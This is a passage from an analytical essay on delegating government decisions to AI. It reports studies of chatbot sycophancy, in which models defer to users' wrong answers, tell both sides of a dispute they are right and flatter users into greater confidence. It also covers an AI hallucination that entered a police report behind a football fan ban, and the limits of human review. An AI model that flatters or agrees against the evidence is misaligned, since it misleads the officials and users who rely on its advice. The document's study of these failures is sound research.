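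Now suppose that the mayor's reasoning leans slightly conservative, with a correlation of 0.1 with the conservative position on each issue. A source that has no knowledge and merely recites the conservative position will also have a correlation of 0.1 with the mayor's reasoning, so the mayor will credit it with an accuracy of 0.5. A neutral source with a true accuracy of 0.4 will have a correlation of 0.08, and the mayor will credit it with 0.4, so the mayor will trust the worthless source more than the useful one.

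The mayor's bias in this example is small, but it has a large effect because the mayor's own knowledge is poor. More evidence doesn't help, since the mayor judges every new report against the same biased standard. Gentzkow and colleagues find that consulting a wide range of sources may not help either. Their result assumes that people are almost blind to their own bias, and they cite a good deal of psychological research to support this. A politician who seriously doubted their own impartiality would be less affected.

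### Political agreement and the sorting of shapes

Experiments can test whether people really reason as these models describe. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether political agreement changes how people judge an unrelated skill. American participants gave opinions on political statements and also sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", an invented category. After each answer, they saw how one of four other people had supposedly answered. For the shapes, they also learned who was right.

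The four other people were really computer programs. Two of them agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two agreed on 20%. In each pair, one program sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other sorted half correctly, which is no better than guessing. Participants then rated how competent each source was at sorting shapes, from 0 to 100.

| Source | Rating in the first experiment | Rating in the second experiment |
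|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded and guessing | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed and accurate | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed and guessing | 56 | 58 |

Accuracy raised participants' ratings of a source, but political agreement raised them about twice as much. In both experiments, participants rated a source who was guessing but shared their politics above an accurate source who did not. They made this mistake even though they had seen the answers marked right or wrong. Most politicians get less feedback than this on their advisers' accuracy.

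The effect on behaviour was less certain. In a later stage, participants could choose which of two sources to consult about each new shape, expecting a bonus for doing well. In the first experiment, they chose the like-minded guesser 30% of the time and the accurate opponent 24%. In the second, the figures were 27% and 23%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers continued only with people who had correctly noticed which sources shared their views, 97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. People who pay less attention to politics might show a smaller effect.

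### Chatbots that share the user's opinion

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) ran a comparable test with a real AI system in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They instructed GPT-5 to argue for or against one of five proposals, such as higher taxes on the rich or quotas for women in leadership. A thousand people in Britain each discussed one proposal with it for three to five minutes, then rated how intelligent, capable and effective it was. These ratings made up its competence score.

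People rated a chatbot higher when it shared their opinion, but the differences were modest. According to the study's regression, someone who leaned one point in favour of a proposal, on a scale from −2 to 2, would rate a chatbot's competence at about 4.1 out of 5 if it argued for the proposal and about 3.7 if it argued against it. For trust, the ratings would be about 3.7 and 3.2. Agreement accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the competence ratings.

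People also rated chatbots that agreed with them as more persuasive, yet changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Some of that change may be a statistical artefact, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation to measure this effect. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which people can learn more from an adviser that disagrees. A minister who kept only the advisers that seemed persuasive might discard the ones most likely to change the minister's mind.

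Neither experiment tests the whole inference from agreement to fitness to govern. Participants in the study by Marks and colleagues carried their judgement over from politics to shapes, but they thought they were judging people. Eder and colleagues tested an AI system, but each participant discussed only one subject with it. Those who rated it highly for "intelligent" may have judged only that conversation, without predicting how the chatbot would handle, say, a budget. In a direct test, a chatbot would agree or disagree with people about politics. Researchers would then show them its record at an unrelated task and ask whether they would put it in charge of that task. People plausibly make this inference about AI, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

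### How readily chatbots agree

A chatbot can acquire a slant without anyone choosing it, unlike the newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, which choose to slant their reports. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if people rate answers that agree with them higher, training will produce models that agree. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, add that developers have little reason to prevent this, since people are more willing to return to a model that agrees with them.

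Cheng and colleagues measured models' tendency to agree with users, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven leading models of the time sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Forum votes are a rough standard of right and wrong, and a model may sometimes have judged better than the readers, but it is hard to believe that the readers were wrong in about half the cases.

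Models also defer to users on matters of fact. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a test in which users stated a wrong answer as their belief. Models from seven families agreed with the wrong answer 64% of the time on average.

Even if a minister doesn't state an opinion before asking for advice, a system that remembers earlier conversations may infer it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave various models a short profile of each student based on those conversations. With the profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to give overly agreeable personal advice and Claude Sonnet 4 became 33% more likely, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Explanations of political issues also moved closer to the student's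 own views, but only when the model could infer those views, which one model did for 45% of the students and another for 71%.

Thirty-eight students are a small sample, and the results varied a lot between models. Still, an official who uses a chatbot as heavily as Germany's digital minister gives it far more material than those students did. If the system remembers those conversations, the minister could ask a neutral question and still get an answer that repeats their own opinion.

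### Agreement and trust

Whether sycophancy increases trust depends on what researchers compare it with. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, in which an AI system responded to a personal conflict. Participants read about an invented conflict in one experiment and discussed a real one from their own lives in the other. Some got a system that took the user's side, and others got one that didn't. Participants rated the agreeable system's answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

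The agreeable system also made people more certain that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. In the Bayesian calculation, a mayor who goes from feeling 60% sure to 80% sure will draw a stronger conclusion from the next three agreements, 70% instead of 58%, without having become any better at judging policy. Flattery can therefore increase both the number of agreements and the weight the user gives each one.

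Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied conversations about policy, which are closer to how a minister would use AI. Two hundred people talked with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini about a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and social media moderation. The ordinary version had no special instructions. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The other two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

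In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The table gives the share of questions that each version answered correctly at the end.

| Version | Right answers after pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 82% |
| Ordinary | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% |

Without any pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge, so they were about equally knowledgeable. But the people who discussed policy trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, rating it 3.7 out of 5 compared with 4.3. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

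This doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no agreed right answers, and the participants never saw how the versions performed under pressure. The objective version may just have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. But an official who chose between systems after a few trial conversations would have much the same evidence as those participants, and would probably choose the ordinary version over a more reliable one.

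The strongly sycophantic version did no better with users than the ordinary one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared a chatbot with an ordinary level of sycophancy to one instructed to make users feel confident in their leanings, and users found the second slightly less useful and less enjoyable. These results fit those of Cheng and colleagues if people dislike a system that challenges them but gain nothing from one that agrees more than they are used to. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as people want.

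If so, companies would gain little by making models more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. But the ordinary level is already high. They mention an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement raised people's trust when it came without flattery. A politician who sees through compliments may therefore still trust a system too much when it simply agrees.

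### Effects on beliefs and decisions

Misplaced trust does most harm if it leads to worse decisions, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Batista and Griffiths tested 557 people on a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, with a chatbot supplying two more examples. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, the example is correct but doesn't help participants tell the two rules apart, because it fits both.

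Only 5.9% of participants who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those given examples drawn at random from all those that fit the rule. Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with one instructed to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. Batista and Griffiths prove that even perfectly rational people who believe the examples are a fair sample can become surer of their initial guesses without getting any closer, as a group, to the truth. A mayor who suggests that road charges work, and then hears about three cities where they did, is in the same situation.

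*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simulation that checking the facts would not solve this problem. A perfectly rational user starts out undecided between a true and a false belief and exchanges up to a hundred messages with a chatbot, which sometimes picks its reply to support whatever the user has just said. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became at least 99% sure of the false belief. With one that always flattered and could make things up, this happened half the time. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Even users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them remained at some risk.

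The simulated user talks to nobody else and receives no other evidence. A mayor will hear about the cities where road charges failed from opponents, officials and a local newspaper. The simulation better shows what could happen to a leader who has stopped listening to them.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest opposing evidence. They gave 1,500 Americans decisions drawn from 30 types, including investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and judging a policy that would raise household incomes but also cause 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes first.

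The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the way the user was already leaning. Yet the conversations brought the decisions of people who had started out on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas pushing them further in the direction they already leaned would have moved them apart. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors also became slightly smaller. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move further apart.

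The most likely explanation is that the other 38% of considerations mattered more. People who lean towards an option have usually thought of the reasons for it already, and are more likely to have missed a reason against it. When the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the benefit disappeared, although people still did not move significantly further apart. Sycophancy therefore made the advice worse, but the ordinary chatbot's advice was useful enough to outweigh its sycophancy. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the chatbot's examples were the only new information people had, so nothing offset the bias in how it chose them.

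This is good evidence that consulting an ordinary chatbot need not make a politician more extreme, but not that the politician would judge its competence correctly. The participants made every decision themselves, and none of these experiments asked people whether they would let the system decide for them. Useful advice could even make the misjudgement more tempting, because a minister who gets good advice from a system that usually agrees with them may trust it with more partly because of the agreement, when only the quality of the advice is a good reason to do so.

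### Voters and representatives who share their values

An obvious objection is that democracies rely on this inference. Voters choose representatives largely because they agree with them, and few people think this irrational. If agreement is a good enough reason to elect someone, it might seem good enough to trust an AI system.

Voters are right to care about agreement, because a representative will face many choices that nobody foresaw during the campaign. On questions of value, such as how much a city should spend to spare its poorest workers a cost, voters want someone who will weigh things as they would. The Bayesian calculation does not apply to pure value questions, because it requires a right answer. Agreement on these questions is evidence of the shared values that voters want. But a representative who shares a voter's values can still run a transport department very badly, and voters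 who ignore this often regret their choice.

Agreement is also better evidence of a politician's values than of a chatbot's. Politicians flatter voters too, but they do much of it in public. A candidate who promises tenants a rent cap and promises landlords there won't be one risks being caught by a reporter. Once elected, the candidate casts recorded votes and answers to a party, so a stated position gives voters at least some idea of what the candidate will do.

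A chatbot can agree with both sides of a dispute in separate private conversations. Naveed and Fain tested this with 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing a personal conflict from the two opposing sides. The ordinary version of the model told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 25% of pairs, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. Two political opponents could likewise each conclude that the system shared their values. Even political views that a model doesn't adapt to the user are a poor guide to its decisions, since models' questionnaire answers did not predict their votes in Barmettler's Swiss test.

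To make agreement more informative, the mayor can hide their own opinion by starting a new session with no stored memory, asking about many unrelated issues, and wording each question in several ways. If the system still agrees, it has probably not copied the mayor. Such agreement is fair evidence that the system's answers to value questions tend to reflect similar priorities, but as evidence that its factual answers are correct, it is only as good as the mayor's own judgement.

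To judge an adviser's competence, the mayor needs answers that can be checked against what happens, such as forecasts of next year's bus ridership or tax receipts. If the adviser is right either 90% or 60% of the time, as before, three correct forecasts would raise the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to 77%. The overconfident mayor reached the same 77% after three agreements, but here the evidence supports it. A single wrong forecast would lower the probability from 50% to 20%, however often the adviser had agreed with the mayor.

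## Whether officials catch the errors in AI advice

The fourth premise of the case against delegation is that officials do not catch errors in AI advice reliably enough for human review to justify using it. A government can accept that its AI adviser makes errors, contradicts itself and flatters its users, and still defend using it on the grounds that an official makes the decisions. An error that the official catches takes a few minutes to correct and harms nobody.

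### What gets through a review

Let p be the share of an adviser's recommendations that are wrong, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of those errors that officials catch. Then:

*share of recommendations that are wrong and get through = p × (1 − d)*

If 50 of 1,000 recommendations (5%) are wrong and officials catch 60% of the errors, they catch 30 and act on the other 20, or 2% of all recommendations.

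A system that is wrong only 2% of the time but is never checked can let through as many errors as a less accurate system whose output is checked. If officials naturally relax as their system improves, the benefit of the improvement can therefore disappear. Rare errors are also tedious to look for. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a finding that AI-written clinical summaries contained invented material in 1.47% of cases. At that rate, a doctor would have to read 68 summaries, on average, to find one that contained any.

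Reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction, by overruling advice that was right. Suppose the advice is always a yes or a no, so that overruling a correct answer produces a wrong one. If officials overrule a share f of the correct advice, the formula becomes:

*share of wrong decisions after review = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f*

The table gives the results when officials catch 60% of errors.

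| Advice that is wrong | Wrong after review if officials overrule no correct advice | If they overrule 2% of it | If they overrule 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 5.4% |

If 5% of the advice is wrong, review does more harm than good once officials overrule more than about 3.2% of the correct answers. If only 1% is wrong, the limit drops to about 0.6%, so reviewers have to be more accurate when the advice is better. In practice, an official who doubts a claim can often look it up before rejecting it, in which case a false alarm only wastes time.

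A detection rate also counts all errors equally. Suppose that 10 of the 50 errors are serious. Officials who catch 29 of the 40 trivial errors but only one of the serious ones still have a detection rate of 60%. This is quite likely if the trivial errors are obvious, like a misspelt name, and the serious ones look plausible.

### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no away supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had recommended keeping them out, and the city council's safety advisory group, a panel of local bodies that advises on large events, had agreed. Part of the police's written case came from an AI system, and several official inquiries have since established how that part came to be included.

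British police put a gold commander in charge of the strategy for an operation and a silver commander in charge of the plan. On 5 September an intelligence manager at the force used Microsoft's Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain. According to a letter to Parliament by Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, the manager emailed the results that day to the silver commander, who noted them in the plan. The manager presented them at the first gold meeting, on 17 September.

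The advisory group decided on 16 October that Maccabi should receive no tickets. The decision caused an outcry, and the prime minister called it wrong. The group arranged to meet again on 24 October, and its chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". In their report, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs had played no such match, and the ban stayed in place.

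The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) records that Guildford twice gave Parliament the wrong explanation for the false match. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it had come from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He learned of Copilot's role three days later, wrote to correct the record on 12 January, and retired that month. The committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

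At least four people or groups could have caught the error before the advisory group relied on it: the silver commander, the gold meeting, the senior officers who approved the report, and the advisory group itself. If each had an independent 60% chance of catching such an error, together they would miss fewer than 3% of them. But each could assume that someone earlier had checked. They may also not have known there was anything unusual to check. The committee saw evidence that the manager's use of Copilot was unauthorised and that the force's leaders did not initially know of it.

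The force had a unit for validating intelligence, but some of the material bypassed it. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary for England and Wales, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the force's report.

### How far Copilot contributed to the ban

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report. Most concern disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax.

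| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham in 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and recalled mentioning 5,000 for a match in Paris |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
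| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
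| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

As far as Cooke could establish, only the first of these, the West Ham sentence, came from Copilot. One interviewee called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford described the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption". The West Ham sentence was the least important of the eight, because it did not describe anyone's behaviour. It was also absent from the spoken briefings of 7 and 16 October, which preceded the original decision.

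The Home Affairs Committee believes AI played a larger part. It concluded from confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It adds that a letter the gold commander sent to the advisory group on 10 October, six days before the ban, already contained some material from an AI search. If so, Copilot may have influenced the recommendation. The committee does not publish the confidential evidence or identify exactly which claims came from the search, so outsiders cannot tell how much those claims mattered.

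In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, said the briefing of 24 October had "underpinned" the ban. This probably overstates how closely the AI error was tied to the decision. The group had first decided eight days before that briefing, so the briefing could only have underpinned the decision at the second meeting. The IOPC is investigating Guildford and four others, one of whom allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

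The police also had real grounds for concern. They had good intelligence that some people in Birmingham intended to "arm themselves", and Dutch officers had said they would never want Maccabi in Amsterdam again. The group might well have banned the supporters even without Copilot. AI certainly supplied one false statement to the case for the ban, and probably a few more, but people had also exaggerated the case in other ways.

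Cooke concluded, and the committee agreed, that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced both what the police told the group and how strongly they put it. The claim about the river shows how strong this bias could be. The police report blamed Maccabi supporters, but the official Dutch reports, which the police had assessed, recorded that the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

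After Guildford left, the force turned Copilot off. Scott Green, the acting chief constable, said it would stay off until guidelines were in place, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. In its final report, the inspectorate instead recommended robust checks on intelligence produced with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Turning Copilot off would have prevented the West Ham error, but the reviewers would still have missed the other errors.

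### Automation bias

People who check machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms in fields such as aviation, overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it and acting on the system's advice when it is wrong. The size of the effect appears to depend on the task, how the system presents its output, and whether people have to answer for the result.

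The best-known experiments on civil servants offer some support to defenders of human review. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, while other information pointed the other way. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the three. However, the experiments only compared the two advisers, so they do not show whether people followed both too readily. The algorithm also gave only a prediction, whereas a language model can write two persuasive pages in support of its advice.

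Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US Military Academy, with the American public on an identification task with an AI aid. When the aid gave wrong advice on easy cases, the odds of following it were about 60% lower for people from West Point than for the public. If members of the public followed such advice 30% of the time (an invented figure), people from West Point would do so about 15% of the time. This difference suggests that a government could catch more errors by choosing or training its reviewers well. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of the kind of person who goes to West Point. Identifying an object is also far easier to check than a policy brief.

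Reviewing the long, finished work that language models produce seems to go wrong in other ways. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, an error with no outward sign. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how sure they felt. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a silent defect. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had that evidence but misread it.

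The participants were not officials, and there were only 36 of them. But they had an advantage over people reading policy advice, because a programmer can run code and see what it does. A minister who reads that a road charge will cut traffic by 20% can't test the claim that way. The Birmingham error also illustrates the difference between generic and diagnostic checks. An officer could have read the sentence about West Ham several times, found it clear and relevant, and approved it. Looking up West Ham's results for November 2023 would have exposed the error.

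There is still little evidence on officials who use language models. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which studies access to food benefits in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. It adds that how best to combine chatbots and caseworkers is still an important problem. Caseworkers apply rules made by others, so they can at least look them up. No comparable trial seems to exist for officials who advise on what the rules should be.

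### Advice that fits what an official believes

An official who checks unwelcome AI advice more closely than welcome advice is more likely to miss errors in the advice they welcome. If people accepted all of a machine's output too easily, automation bias would at least let errors through whether or not the advice was welcome.

Suppose the mayor who is considering a road charge already favours it. Over a year, the adviser makes 50 errors that make the charge look better than it is and 50 that make it look worse. The mayor catches 45 of the errors that make it look worse but only 15 of those that make it look better. The detection rate is 60%, as before, but 35 of the 40 errors that get through favour the charge. The mayor's review has introduced a slant that the adviser's errors did not have.

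Sycophancy makes this worse. If the adviser leans towards what the mayor wants to hear, perhaps 80 of the 100 errors will favour the charge. A mayor who checks as carefully as before will catch 24 of those 80 and 18 of the other 20, so the detection rate falls from 60% to 42%.

Experiments only partly support the idea of selective acceptance. In their second experiment, with 904 members of the public, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This suggests that the bias affects how people judge advice in general. The third experiment found no such pattern among civil servants, but it took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused many parents of benefits fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that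 the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials can learn to resist a bias they have just seen in the news, but the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it extends to less publicized biases.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of people's beliefs from before and after they saw an AI recommendation. People with extreme beliefs hardly changed them when the AI agreed, and changed them much more when it disagreed. This suggests that people don't simply dismiss unwelcome advice.

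Some of that asymmetry is unavoidable, because someone who is 95% sure can gain at most five points of confidence but can lose 95. It still gives some reason to hope that an AI adviser could correct a stubborn minister. It is less relevant to whether the minister would catch an error, because the experiment measured how far people's beliefs moved, not whether they checked the advice. A minister who is still 95% sure after the AI agrees may decide that no further work is needed.

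### Laws that put a person in charge

Many governments have dealt with faulty algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green objected that all of them rely on people to tell when an algorithm is wrong, which people have mostly failed to do in experiments. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often add new biases in doing so.

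Green also argues that such policies can do harm even when officials follow them. Requiring human review makes it easier to approve a system that would otherwise look too unreliable, because reviewers are supposed to catch its errors. When they don't, they get the blame instead of whoever bought the system. The US Transportation Department's plan to draft safety rules with AI fits this description well, since it relies on staff to catch the errors.

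The studies behind this argument predate today's language models, and the results from West Point and the Dutch civil servants are better than one would expect from Green's account. It is harder to dismiss his proposal that an agency relying on human review should first produce evidence that its reviewers can do the job, and let the public examine that evidence before it adopts the system. An agency could do this fairly cheaply by planting known errors in a sample of AI-written briefs, giving the briefs to reviewers who do not know which ones contain errors, and counting both the errors caught (d in the earlier formula) and the correct claims wrongly rejected (f). None of the governments that have brought AI into policymaking appears to have published either figure.

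*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, on how well people and AI perform together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This shortfall was concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

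Combining people with AI tended to give better results than either alone when the people were more accurate, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The formula for overruling correct advice predicts this, since a reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad overrules more correct advice when more of the advice is correct.

Those who say that AI advice is safe because a person makes the final decision have to explain why the person so often fails to improve on the machine. Someone who favours giving AI decision authority can use the same finding to argue for removing the person. That argument is strong for questions with a right answer, where tests have shown that the system is more accurate than officials. It is harder to apply to public policy, because nobody can identify the better decision-maker without a standard for good decisions. Most of the experiments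 also took place before chatbots were in wide use, so their average result may not describe current systems.

### Time, independent sources and a reason to disagree

Defenders of human review can answer that these failures happened because governments did it badly, and that review works when reviewers have enough time, can consult sources other than the AI system, and have a reason to disagree with it. These conditions are sensible, and the Birmingham case gives some idea of how much each one improves review.

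If a brief contains 100 factual claims and each takes five minutes to check, a full review takes more than eight hours, which may be longer than an official would have needed to write the brief. Most reviewers will therefore check only a sample. If two of the 100 claims are false, a random sample of ten has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. A good reviewer will do better by choosing the claims that the decision depends on. But having time to check doesn't ensure that anyone will. The false match was in the police's plans for seven weeks before it reached the advisory group.

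The police also had independent sources in the Dutch reports and a Google search on Maccabi's earlier match in Britain, which a football officer had run in addition to the Copilot search. Neither stopped the errors, because people who have already reached a conclusion can read a contrary source and miss what is in it. Cooke notes that the force spoke only to the Dutch police, and apparently not to forces in places where Maccabi had played more recently. Sources are most useful to a reviewer when someone with no stake in the conclusion chooses them.

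On 9 October the advisory group's chair wrote to the police asking for a clearer rationale and mentioned that their proposal had been challenged. The gold commander replied with the letter that contained several of the false claims about Amsterdam. When the chair asked again two weeks later, the police supplied the report with eight inaccuracies. Both times the group took its doubts to the people who had made the case, and they responded with a stronger one. An official who asks a chatbot whether it is sure may likewise get a stronger case for the same answer.

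Reviewers found errors when they wanted to find them and checked other sources. Journalists at *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about claims in the report, and the police did not recognise some of them. Members of Parliament questioned the chief constable twice. Inspectors obtained about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, one of whom told them about Copilot. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a similar court case, in which a lawyer's filing cited judgments that did not exist and the trial court relied on them in its order. An appeal court later set the order aside. People who appeal have already lost, so they have a good reason to look up the judgments cited against them.

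The reply is therefore right that determined, independent reviewers can catch AI errors, but it is a much weaker defence of routine advice, because a cabinet that receives AI analysis of every agenda item cannot hold an inquiry into each one. The people with the best reasons to disagree are usually outside the government, and they often see the advice only after the decision, if at all. In Birmingham, the journalists, members of Parliament and inspectors all did their work after the match on 6 November.

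## The reply that human politicians make errors too

As far as inspectors could establish, Copilot produced one of the eight inaccuracies in the Birmingham police report and people produced the other seven. Supporters of giving AI systems more authority can point to many records like this. They argue that every decision-maker makes mistakes, so an AI system's errors are a reason to deny it power only if whoever decides instead does better. They add that if politicians do worse, refusing to delegate harms the public by allowing mistakes that a better system would have avoided.

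### Comparing expected losses

Error rates alone cannot settle which decision-maker is better, because some errors cost far more than others. The comparison has to include both:

*expected loss per decision = chance of an error × average cost of an error*

Suppose a minister gets 10% of decisions wrong and each error costs £1 million on average. Over 1,000 decisions, the minister makes 100 errors, which cost £100 million in total. An AI system that gets 5% wrong makes only 50 errors, but if each costs £3 million on average, the total is £150 million. The system would then be the worse choice, even though it makes half as many errors.

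In this example, the system and the minister would do equal harm overall if each of the system's errors were twice as harmful as each of the minister's. The more accurate the system becomes, the more harmful each of its errors can be before the minister is the better choice.

| AI system's error rate | How many times more its errors can cost before it does worse than a minister who errs 10% of the time |
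|---|---|
| 5% | 2 |
| 2% | 5 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 |

An AI system's errors may well cost more, since one system can repeat the same error in every office that uses it. But its speed can save money. If the minister takes months over each decision and every delay costs £100,000, the minister's total loss rises to £200 million, and the system becomes the better choice because it loses £150 million.

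The comparison should also include a minister who consults the system and then decides. If that minister errs in 7% of 1,000 decisions, at £1 million per error, the loss is £70 million before the cost of delay. A system could therefore outperform an unaided minister and still do worse than a minister who consults it. Consulting the system won't always give the best results, because people who make decisions with AI have tended to do worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

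Nobody has measured how often ministers or AI systems make errors in real policy decisions. But researchers have measured some of the skills that good decisions require, such as predicting events and knowing what voters want.

### Human errors about events, voters and risks

The best-known evidence on political forecasting is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, who estimated the chances of events such as wars and the break-up of multi-ethnic states. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) write in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts were overconfident and had difficulty outperforming even simple statistical models. Other writers often cite the study as proof that experts do no better than random guessing.

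That reading is too harsh. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so they had little to gain or lose from their records. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that experts are bad forecasters but other people are worse. The participants were also the kind of experts who advise ministers, so the study does not show how well ministers would have done.

Human forecasting can also improve. From 2011 to 2013 the American intelligence community sponsored a forecasting tournament with more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. The winning team, which Tetlock helped to lead, put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did having them work together. Better ways of combining their forecasts added another 35%. The team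 also put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite groups that did better still. Governments could use these methods to reduce forecasting errors without AI, so a fair comparison would allow for improvement in ministers as well as in AI systems.

Politicians also misjudge what their own voters want, although they have strong reasons to know. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) compared what American politicians believed about opinion in their districts with estimates of actual opinion there. It used 3,765 surveys of politicians from 2012 and 2014, covering nine issues. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, by more than 20 percentage points on gun control. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that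 their constituents opposed it by three to one.

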